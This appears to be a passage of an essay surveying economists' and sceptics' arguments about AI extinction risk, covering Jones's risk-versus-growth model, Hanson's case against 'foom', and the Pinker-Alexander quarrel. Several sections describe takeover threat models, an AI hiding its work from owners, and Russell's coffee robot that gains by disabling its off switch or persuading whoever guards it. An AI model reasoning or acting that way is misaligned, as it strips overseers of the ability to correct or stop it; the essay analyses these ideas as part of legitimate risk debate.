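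Governments have abused new powers many times, so this forecast requires less speculation than one about superintelligence. But it fits awkwardly with his advice to keep racing, since a government would come to own the most powerful AI by winning an arms race. The objection is also stronger against a worldwide ban, which would need states to inspect and punish, than against putting outside evaluators in a few companies, which would need much less state power. And anyone weighing the danger of an overbearing state against the danger of extinction has to roughly estimate both, which Cowen has declined to do for extinction.

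### The demand for a model

On EconTalk, Cowen put the burden of proof on people who warn of AI extinction. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the key passages. Cowen said he had asked well-informed people whether anyone had a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end. People who fear pandemics or climate change, he said, can point to many models, which others inspect and test against data, but in about twenty years of discussing AI "there isn't a single model done". He described his challenge as an invitation to join "the discourse of science" by publishing models whose assumptions everyone could discuss.

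It is reasonable to want a model, because whoever builds one has to specify how fast things happen and which steps depend on which, whereas someone making a verbal argument can change it whenever it is attacked.

Several people took up the challenge. Joe Brenton opened a prediction market on whether Cowen would accept by October 2023 that a model existed. In an exchange with Brenton, Samuel Martin suggested the MTAIR project, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a report by Joseph Carlsmith; both link probability estimates for successive steps. Another commenter built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems are better at deceiving humans than humans are at overseeing them. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen found it cool but "not actual evidence". That seems fair, because its results depend on its author's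 assumptions about deception and oversight, which nobody had tested against data.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Cowen was wrong to demand a mathematical model. He imagined someone ten million years ago trying to model the threat that the descendants of chimpanzee-like apes posed to the descendants of ground sloths. Humans did go on to displace other species, but the forecaster would have had no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush an ape in a fight. The forecaster would have had to tell speculative stories about apes inventing "a thing called weapons", and Byrnes doubted that Cowen would call that a mathematical model.

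Byrnes shows that a danger can be real even when no testable model of it is possible, so the lack of a model isn't evidence of safety. But his example also supports Cowen's objection, because the forecaster with the story about apes couldn't have shown that it was better than a rival's story about sloths, and most such stories would have been wrong.

A less ambitious proposal in the same discussion was to model only the intelligence explosion. The commenter who made it compared two kinds of self-improvement. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until all the ore is in use. Software that searches for better versions of itself can also keep improving, but each round may bring a smaller gain. A model could estimate which pattern AI research follows, and it could be checked against history. If it implies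 that AI should have taken over in 1982, for example, something is wrong with it. The model would cover only one part of the extinction argument, but data exist for that part. The commenter offered $300 for such a model.

Cowen's two complaints conflict, because if nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, no model of them could pass his test. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made this point by calling any mathematical model at this stage a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen himself invokes against the worriers. Cowen can resolve the conflict by saying that he issued the challenge to expose how little the worriers know, but then their failure to meet it supports agnosticism rather than the conclusion that the risk is low. By August 2026 he was applying a different test, challenging worriers to bet on their views in the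 financial markets, as in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026).

Economists who offer formal models complain that journals don't want them. Growiec, a Polish growth economist who calls himself a "doomer", says that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and that editors prefer to play safe. His 2025 paper with Klaus Prettner, *The Economics of p(doom)*, finds that in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction justifies spending more to reduce it. Journals rejected the paper seven times without sending it to reviewers. When one finally did, a referee objected that its probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support, which is close to Cowen's own complaint. Growiec and Prettner's experience suggests that joining the scientific debate is harder than Cowen implied, though as rejected authors they are not neutral judges of journals.

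### Jones's model of growth against extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist known for his models of economic growth, did publish such a model. It began as rough arithmetic done out of curiosity, and the result surprised him, according to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where he is a senior fellow. The working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), came out six months after Cowen's EconTalk episode, and the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024.

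Jones imagines a society that decides how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a probability δ (delta) that everyone dies. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*^(−δ*T*). Society picks the *T* that maximizes expected wellbeing. Because death counts as zero, this is the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing, *u*(*c*), that survivors get from their consumption.

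Running the AI for one more year risks losing everything with probability δ and makes survivors richer by *g*. The society should continue until the two balance:

*v*(*c*) = *g* / δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

Here *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing that a little extra consumption adds, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6 today. *v* rises as people get richer, because a year of life brings them more wellbeing while extra money adds less.

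Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, *g*/δ is 10, which is more than 6, so the society should switch the AI on and run it until the value of life has risen to 10. If the risk is 2 percent, the ratio is only 5, and the society should never switch it on. The break-even point is a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent, or one in 60.

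How long to run the AI depends on γ (gamma), the standard measure of risk aversion, which captures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent are:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
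| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

So a society with the lowest risk aversion should accept a one-in-three chance of ending human existence in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards, and a somewhat more cautious one should stop after less than five years. The more cautious society stops sooner because its wellbeing has a ceiling. With γ at 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could provide, and so has little left to gain. Jones points out that the poor gain more from extra consumption and would rationally accept more risk than the rich.

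In Jones's second model, society chooses once between growing at 2 percent without AI and adopting AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction. He calculates the highest risk worth taking for 10 percent growth and for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

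| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at exactly 1, a singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that many economists use values above 1. At those values, infinite wealth would justify hardly more risk than fast growth would, because utility has a ceiling.

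Longer lives change the answer much more. They are what extinction would take away, so their value doesn't shrink as people get richer. Halving the death rate cuts the model's annual discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more. A gamble for that gain breaks even at a 25 percent chance of losing everything, close to the figures in the table.

The acceptable risk depends even more on medicine when Jones gives future generations more weight. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk of a singularity falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings no medical gains. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives.

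### Does the model answer Cowen?

Cowen asked for a model of how the world would end. Jones's model takes the chance of that as an input and calculates how much risk a society should accept. Jones calls his values of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". Nothing in the equations describes an AI, its aims or how it might kill anyone, and no data could test the assumed yearly risk.

Yet the model shows the problem with treating extinction as one distant possibility among many. At the lowest level of risk aversion, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from forty years of AI to none, though both figures would fit Cowen's word "distant". His conclusion could still be right under the model. If AI would greatly lengthen lives and the one-time risk is 10 percent, society should go ahead with AI at every level of risk aversion in Jones's table. At Alexander's 33 percent,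 the two more cautious societies should refuse, even if AI would let people live 200 years.

Those medical gains justify so much risk partly because Jones leaves out the option of waiting, though he acknowledges that delaying AI while safety research lowers the danger may be best. He also acknowledges that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and treating it that way would lower the acceptable risk.

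Tom Houlden added some of the missing choices in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that summarises and extends the paper. When the economy can grow at 2 percent without AI, the best length of time to run the AI falls, in one case from 37 years to 15. Houlden then tested a six-month pause that cuts a 1 percent yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth, assuming that AI brings 30 percent growth. The pause was worthwhile only with fairly low risk aversion, and then only if it achieved the larger cut or society gave the future more weight. He warns against taking the numbers literally.

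Other economists have studied what prevention is worth. Growiec and Prettner cite a paper by Jones on how much to spend on reducing the risk, and *The Paradox of Doom*, which argues that acknowledging the risk weakens the incentive to prevent it.

Cowen forecasts much less growth than the 10 percent in Jones's model. He signed a statement, which the Cato Institute discussed on a podcast, saying that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. But he expects AI to raise annual growth only from about 2 percent to 2.5 percent, because of human bottlenecks, according to the description of his keynote talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). Jones doesn't predict very rapid growth either, as Cowen told Patel; Jones uses 10 percent to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Putting 2.5 percent into Jones's second model, without medical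 gains, lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9 to about 0.8 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to about 0.4 percent at γ = 3. Cowen could answer that an AI slow to change the economy would also be slow to threaten anyone. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how a radical technology will unfold, which he has said nobody can make.

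## Economists who expect gradual change under existing institutions

Cowen thinks nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do. Robin Hanson, who teaches economics at the same university, is much more willing to forecast. He expects AI to become far more capable than people and eventually to push them out of the centre of economic life, but he doesn't expect one system to outgrow all the others and kill everybody. He thinks AI will improve through many small advances, with many competing owners, and that the laws and markets that restrain powerful people today will also restrain powerful machines.

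### The assumptions behind foom

Much of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about which past events AI would resemble. Hanson chose the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. In Scott Alexander's summary of this view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people invent and improve things over decades or centuries, and each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. No single workshop got so far ahead that it could conquer the rest. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might get that far ahead, because an AI that improves itself has no close parallel in industrial history. According to Hanson, people on Yudkowsky's side accept only the rise of the human brain, and perhaps of life itself, as fair comparisons.

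Yudkowsky's 2023 interview gave the hosts of Bankless what one of them called an existential crisis, and in a follow-up episode they asked Hanson whether everyone was going to die. Hanson told Bankless that Yudkowsky's ending needs a whole pile of assumptions:

- Someone gives a fairly ordinary AI system the task of improving itself, and it finds a method far better than anything available to the rest of the world.
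- The method works for nearly every kind of task and keeps working through many orders of magnitude, whereas most innovations are narrow and soon run out.
- The owners, who test the system and make money from it, notice nothing until it can hide or defend itself.
- At some point it turns from a tool into an agent with plans of its own.
- Its goals, which were harmless at the start, change radically.
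- It grows more powerful than everyone else combined without developing any internal conflicts.

Hanson has put the chance of the whole sequence at much less than one percent. He also explained that foom has to be fast mainly to account for why owners don't stop the system. At first the system is no stronger than thousands of other AIs, which owners could use against it if they spotted trouble.

The list is a good account of what the fastest version of the story requires, but its items aren't independent. A method that greatly improves an AI's general ability would probably also help it to hide, so multiplying the probabilities makes the total look too small. The danger also doesn't require every item. Yudkowsky doesn't need an AI's goals to change, because he thinks training never instils the intended ones in the first place. A reader made this objection in the comments on *Linkpost What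 are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023*, and another replied that GPT-4 plainly behaved as its makers wanted, unless it was deceiving everybody. Someone also pointed out in the comments that many people who fear AI have a slow takeover in mind.

Hanson's point about agents has held up worst. He expected most AIs to do narrow jobs, such as planning a taxi's route, and thought it implausible that a route planner would start making plans for the world. That is still implausible, but AI companies have since built general systems and sold them as agents, so the concern no longer depends on a narrow system becoming an agent by accident.

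### Why AIs might respect property

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson's default forecast is what he calls "lawful capitalism". He expects companies to build AIs to fill jobs that people used to do, so an AI lawyer would have to talk and act somewhat like a human one. Customers would leave companies whose AIs misbehave, and courts would make those companies pay. The worst failures would look like a military coup or a manager stealing from shareholders, which seldom endanger the rest of the world. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the owner, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

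Liability works well for a taxi crash but protects much less against extinction, since no court would be left to award damages and no insurer could pay them. A company deciding how much to spend on safety would count the loss of its own business but not the loss of everyone else's lives.

Even a lawful future could be harsh. As AIs become more valuable, Hanson expects wealth to shift to the AIs and to people who own them or the hardware, energy and land they need. Nearly everyone else lives on wages, and he writes that if the change came suddenly, most people might starve without enough charity. He proposes insurance that pays out only if robots suddenly take most jobs, backed by a worldwide portfolio of the assets that would then be valuable, so that people could retire on the proceeds.

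AIs might simply take retired humans' savings. Hanson replies that working adults could kill today's pensioners and take their savings, but don't. He attributes this less to kindness than to the institutions that workers and pensioners both rely on, since anyone who joined in such a robbery would have to worry about being robbed next. A large population of AIs with different aims would also need law to settle their own disputes, and so would have the same reason to leave retired humans alone. A single all-powerful AI would not have this reason because it would have no other AIs to settle disputes with, so Hanson thinks the number of AIs matters more than their goals.

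The comparison is weaker than it looks because workers expect to become pensioners, and many have retired parents, while no AI will ever become a human. Legal systems have also protected insiders while dispossessing outsiders, as when European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves but took land from Native Americans, often in breach of treaties. AIs that need property law could likewise apply it only to one another. Copies of one model may also coordinate more easily than rival humans do, so millions of AIs may not have millions of independent interests.

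Law also needs an enforcer stronger than the lawbreakers. Paul Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, doubts that governments will remain stronger. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If he is right, the institutions in Hanson's forecast may be outmatched before competition can take effect.

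Hanson concedes some of this. He told Bankless that a war between humans and robots was far more likely than a takeover by a single AI, but added that future coalitions could just as well form around age, wealth or profession. He also said that people might suffer as horses did when cars replaced them.

### Fear of AI as fear of descendants

Hanson traces much of the alarm about AI to a dislike of the future in general. In a 2023 blog post, *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he argues from three premises: human cultures can vary enormously; they have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy; and economic and technical change will probably become more than fifty times faster within about a century. He concludes that humanity's descendants will soon hold values that people alive today would reject, even if nobody builds a thinking machine.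 If that happens within a lifetime, people with the older values will encounter these descendants, who will be stronger than they are.

He thinks foom differs from this default mainly in that the descendants are made of metal, the change is implausibly fast, and a single AI has less reason to respect the property of obsolete humans. He argues that people who glimpse any such future tend to vote against it, as they did with nuclear energy, and that most past progress survived because voters didn't see it coming.

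A person can dislike change and still be right about a particular danger. A commenter under the post thought that "all humans die" was an important difference for Hanson to leave out of his list, and I agree. Medieval peasants might be appalled by how their descendants live, but extinction would leave no human descendants at all. Hanson's best answer is that AIs are family too. When a Bankless host objected that a machine has no evolutionary history to give it human values, Hanson replied that companies don't pick algorithms at random and that language models are modelled on people. Patel made a similar point to Yudkowsky about human text, and both arguments are open to the same doubt about how deep the resemblance goes.

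Hanson wrote that peaceful retirement is "far from assured" if culture changes as much in ten years as it now does in a thousand.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Some economists who say little about AI revolts doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly. Jones, whose model of growth and extinction assumed 10 percent growth, has since examined what might hold growth back. In a paper for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones compares the economy in 2026 to a chain only as strong as its weakest link. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they can do, but people, who improve slowly, still have to do the rest.

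In a simple case, the gains from automation are modest for a long time and then very large. Suppose a product requires many tasks, all of them essential, and AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and for free. People can then spend all their time on the rest, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half the work only doubles output, while automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten and automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred.

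Jones therefore expects bottlenecks to delay the transformation without preventing it. If AI eventually automates nearly every weak link, he thinks annual growth could rise from its usual 2 percent to more than 5 percent. He considers both a great acceleration and business as usual possible over the next 25 to 30 years, but expects something in between. He also writes that catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons deserve to be taken seriously. Jones finished the paper before he went on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which began paying him at the end of June 2026.

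Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, published the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI could affect about a fifth of the tasks in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate under a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI cut the cost of these tasks by an average of about 14 percent, total productivity would rise by roughly 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

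Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his inputs came from studies of much weaker systems. He also left out any revolution in scientific research because he thought it unlikely within ten years, an assumption that looks much worse after 2026. Investment has grown far faster than the small gain he predicted would seem to justify. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will reach 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2026 and 2.8 percent in 2028. But investors can be wrong, and Goldman Sachs notes that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at between 2 and 5 percent of GDP. The spending is therefore compatible with a technology as important as the railways, and Acemoglu's ten-year forecast period still has years left.

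The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the argument from growth to safety in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of adoption. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades as well, most slowly where mistakes can kill people. They don't think greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, since people decide what a system is allowed to do. They would rely on familiar controls such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, and on making society better able to recover from failures.

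Narayanan later debated Kokotajlo, whose "AI 2027" makes nearly the opposite forecast. Bankless billed the episode as "a professor and hype buster" against a former OpenAI researcher. They disagree partly about where the danger begins. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day, so slow adoption by customers gives little protection from dangers that begin inside the company.

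Bottlenecks also limit production more reliably than they limit destruction, because production depends on every link in the economy, while an attack may depend on only a few. But to survive without people, an AI would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, so it would face the same bottlenecks.

### Mathematics and code in 2026

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that it was probably too early to put effort into reducing AI risk, and that the AI boom at the time didn't look different to him from earlier ones. An economics writer on Econlib agreed with him that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, because the writer believes observation teaches us more than imagination does.

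By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This boom was different from earlier ones, and anyone who expected machines to stay far below human experts in abstract reasoning was wrong.

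The bottleneck argument has held up better this year. Weak links should matter least in mathematics, which needs no building permits, suppliers or patients. Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, makes a similar concession in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos, and that AIs are still worse than humans at almost everything. Well-defined programming tasks are a small part of an industry that he estimates makes up 1 percent of the economy.

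But Patel thinks progress on narrow tasks can lead to broader abilities. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, and he argues that much AI research is like this. One standard measure is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which a computer can score immediately. If AIs become very good at improving such scores, he expects the resulting models to be better at many other things too, as models were after past advances in training. He imagines the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 happening again in a single year.

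Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that deciding what to measure is most of the work, because systems learn to game a bad measure. Patel replied that plenty of good measures exist, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else, so Patel expects AIs to learn to do it too.

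On this evidence Hanson was right that progress comes in many small pieces, but that may not help his case much. If AIs can quickly find thousands of small improvements, progress could be as fast as foom without any single great discovery. Hanson also expected many competitors, and so far he has been right, since Google and OpenAI are level with Anthropic or close behind it. Theorems are not evidence about whether property law would protect people from much stronger machines.

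### Erdil and Kokotajlo

The trading firm Jane Street, which hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky's live debate in 2011, advertised a successor panel for October 2026 in the notes to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). Two of the panel's four speakers, Kokotajlo and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, met on Patel's podcast in November. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he thought they would.

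In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AIs find ever better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data. Each improvement speeds up the next, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence and gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years. Patel summarizes Erdil's view as around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 percent and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

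None of these figures is a probability of extinction. Kokotajlo corrected Patel for introducing him as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless companies slow down a great deal, but this needn't mean that everyone dies.

Erdil has changed his position considerably. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he was starting a company to automate all work, told Patel that human-level general AI was three decades away. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) lists their forecast as 2045 or later and reports that they didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible. Erdil's central estimate for full automation is now 2040. He still thinks it is too early to pause, though he sees a one-in-five chance of such an upheaval within about two years. He and Kokotajlo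 agree that society needs a workable plan even at the lower figure, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

They also disagreed about how AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. This is the question Hanson raised about the pensioners, and it remains even if AI develops more slowly. Their predictions about timing will be easier to check. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

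## The objection that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate

Hanson trusts law and competition to restrain powerful machines. Other sceptics doubt that machines would need much restraint, because they see no reason a very intelligent system would want power over anyone. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has brought this view to the widest audience, first in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and again in a public quarrel with Scott Alexander in autumn 2026. LeCun, Mitchell and the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan reach similar conclusions for different reasons.

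### Cleverness and ambition

Pinker argues that natural selection is a competition, so it gave many animals, including humans, a drive to beat their rivals. Engineers design AI for a purpose, and he thinks it would have no such drive unless somebody put one in. He jokes that women are already a highly intelligent form of life without the urge to conquer. LeCun points to orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling one another. He concludes that the wish to dominate belongs to social species and has little to do with intelligence.

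Pinker also thinks that people who worry about AI reason badly. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (March 2023) quoted his complaint that their discussions pile one dubious assumption on another and are "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and much else. Cowen called this harsh but close to his own opinion.

Mitchell's objection partly conflicts with Pinker's. In a 2019 *New York Times* article about Stuart Russell's work, she argued that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. She doubted that anyone could strip these away and leave a pure intelligence to pursue an arbitrary goal. Pinker and LeCun, by contrast, hold that intelligence and goals are separate. Risk advocates agree, and their orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If it is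 true, high intelligence is no reason to expect a system to be either ambitious or kind. Mitchell's view avoids this difficulty but creates another, since a machine that needed humanlike desires to think well might also acquire the unpleasant ones.

Jordan mostly rejects the vocabulary. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd idea. In his summary, Hinton argues that researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, and that many copies could pool what they learn and so improve exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He studies AI as part of an economy in which many people and machines exchange information, and thinks a single all-knowing mind is the wrong thing to imagine. LeCun does expect machines to surpass people in every field eventually, though not by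 enlarging today's language models. This expectation does not make him more worried. According to a *Fortune* headline from October 2026, listed in the notes to Picture Me Coding's *Are We All Going To Die?*, he has "zero concerns" about extinction.

### The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate "anywhere, anytime". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later because he regards formal debates as a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing instead. He apologised for any offence but called most extinction scenarios "preposterous", including one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable"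 and answering his arguments. Pinker responded with a long essay on 23 November.

Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than this suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both men think AI is dangerous, want regulation and oppose a ban. Alexander's opposition seems conditional, since Robbins also portrays him as seeing a permanent ban on smarter minds as the alternative if alignment research fails.

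Pinker begins his letter by saying that his opponents treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that increases from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replied that his argument relies on the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", not a philosophical one. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in this sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability.

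Alexander also defended the idea that intelligence is one quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Pinker has written about *g* in humans. Alexander cited studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds, and said that AI models show the same pattern across generations. He said the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

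Pinker stuck to his position in November. Intelligence, in Robbins's summary of his reply, is a mechanism and "not an elixir".

The pattern among AI models is weaker evidence that intelligence is a single quantity than Alexander suggests. Each generation uses more computing power and better data, and its makers work on many skills at once, so most abilities would rise together even if they were separate. But his argument doesn't depend on this. If every mechanism improves until it beats the human one, the resulting machine will be just as capable whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. Pinker's objection does weaken a common assumption in these arguments, that an AI brilliant at mathematics or programming will also be brilliant at persuading people, running factories and winning wars.

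Even if intelligence is a single quantity, more of it might bring less power than risk advocates expect. Richard Hanania's *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* introduces an email exchange with Pinker that grew out of Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. If returns diminish, a mind twice as clever as the best human might achieve only slightly more. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the extinction argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points instead to Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. Go shows that nothing special happens at the human level, but it is an unusually favourable case because the rules are fully known and a program can play itself millions of times, whereas nobody can test a vaccine that way.

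### Knowledge that takes time

The second half of Pinker's point about intelligence is that "understanding does not obey Moore's Law", a line quoted in *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to his 2018 book. Moore's Law is the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. People gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality. A faster computer can propose explanations more quickly, but a test that involves growing cells still takes days.

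Jordan also complains that language models have no error bars, as Schrepel summarises in *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem*. Their answers sound equally certain about everything, and nobody tracks how old or representative their data is. Much knowledge also stays local, because people want privacy or companies want an advantage over competitors. Jordan therefore thinks a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little sense.

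These are good reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's story of microscopic diamond machines, in which the AI seems to succeed without a long series of failed prototypes. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the general danger, because an AI wouldn't have to be omniscient to do great harm. A superintelligence could use existing knowledge of computer security or disease, and have humans or robots run any further experiments. AI agents are also gaining access to some of the local knowledge Jordan describes, as businesses let them use their files and email.

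Slow experiments would matter most if they gave people time to notice what an AI was doing. An AI that needed years of laboratory work to prepare an attack would have to hide that work or pass it off as something useful, such as medical research.

### When power serves a goal

The usual reply to Pinker's argument about motives is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system could seek power without any wish to dominate if power would help it achieve its goals. Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he overlooks this when he mocks the idea of a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination", and one wondered whether he had never read about it. That is unlikely, because he had discussed the dangers of AI with Russell on a podcast in 2020.

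Russell's example of the coffee robot illustrates the reply. Suppose a robot gets one point if it delivers the coffee and nothing if it doesn't, and there is a probability *p* that someone will switch it off first. The robot can disable its off switch, but doing so uses time and effort worth *c* points. It can expect 1 − *p* points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it disables it, so it does better to disable the switch whenever *c* is less than *p*. If *p* is 10 percent and *c* is 0.01, for example, it can expect 0.90 points with the switch left alone and 0.99 with it disabled. The robot has this incentive even though it has no ambition or fear of death and nobody programmed it to resist.

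LeCun answered Russell in a public Facebook exchange in 2019. He said that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. In the coffee example, the designer could subtract *f* points for touching the switch, and the robot would then leave it alone whenever *c* + *f* is greater than *p*. A penalty of one point would always be enough. LeCun also said that designers could add further terms if a machine misbehaved in unforeseen ways, much as societies use laws and education to shape people. And if a robot only has to fetch coffee, the switch no longer affects its objective once the coffee has arrived.

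Pinker gives a similar answer in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, published on Why Evolution Is True in 2019. He writes that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, since even a Cuisinart food processor has a safety guard. In his book, he also argues that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means. He therefore finds it incoherent to imagine a machine clever enough to conquer the world but too stupid to see that its owner didn't want everyone turned into paperclips.

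He has been partly right on the last point. Early thought experiments often featured a machine that takes a careless instruction literally, and modern language models are very good at working out what people mean. But someone can understand another person's wishes without sharing them, as a con artist does with a victim. People who warn about AI risk mainly expect a superintelligence to know what people wanted but have other aims.

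LeCun's safeguard works in the example because the designer writes the robot's objective and the robot pursues exactly that. He has proposed building AI systems this way, with fixed guardrails on every plan they make. Today's leading companies cannot specify a model's aims so directly. Penalizing the robot for touching the switch also leaves other routes open, such as persuading the person who guards the switch. LeCun's answer is therefore better as a research proposal than as reassurance about the models companies sell today.

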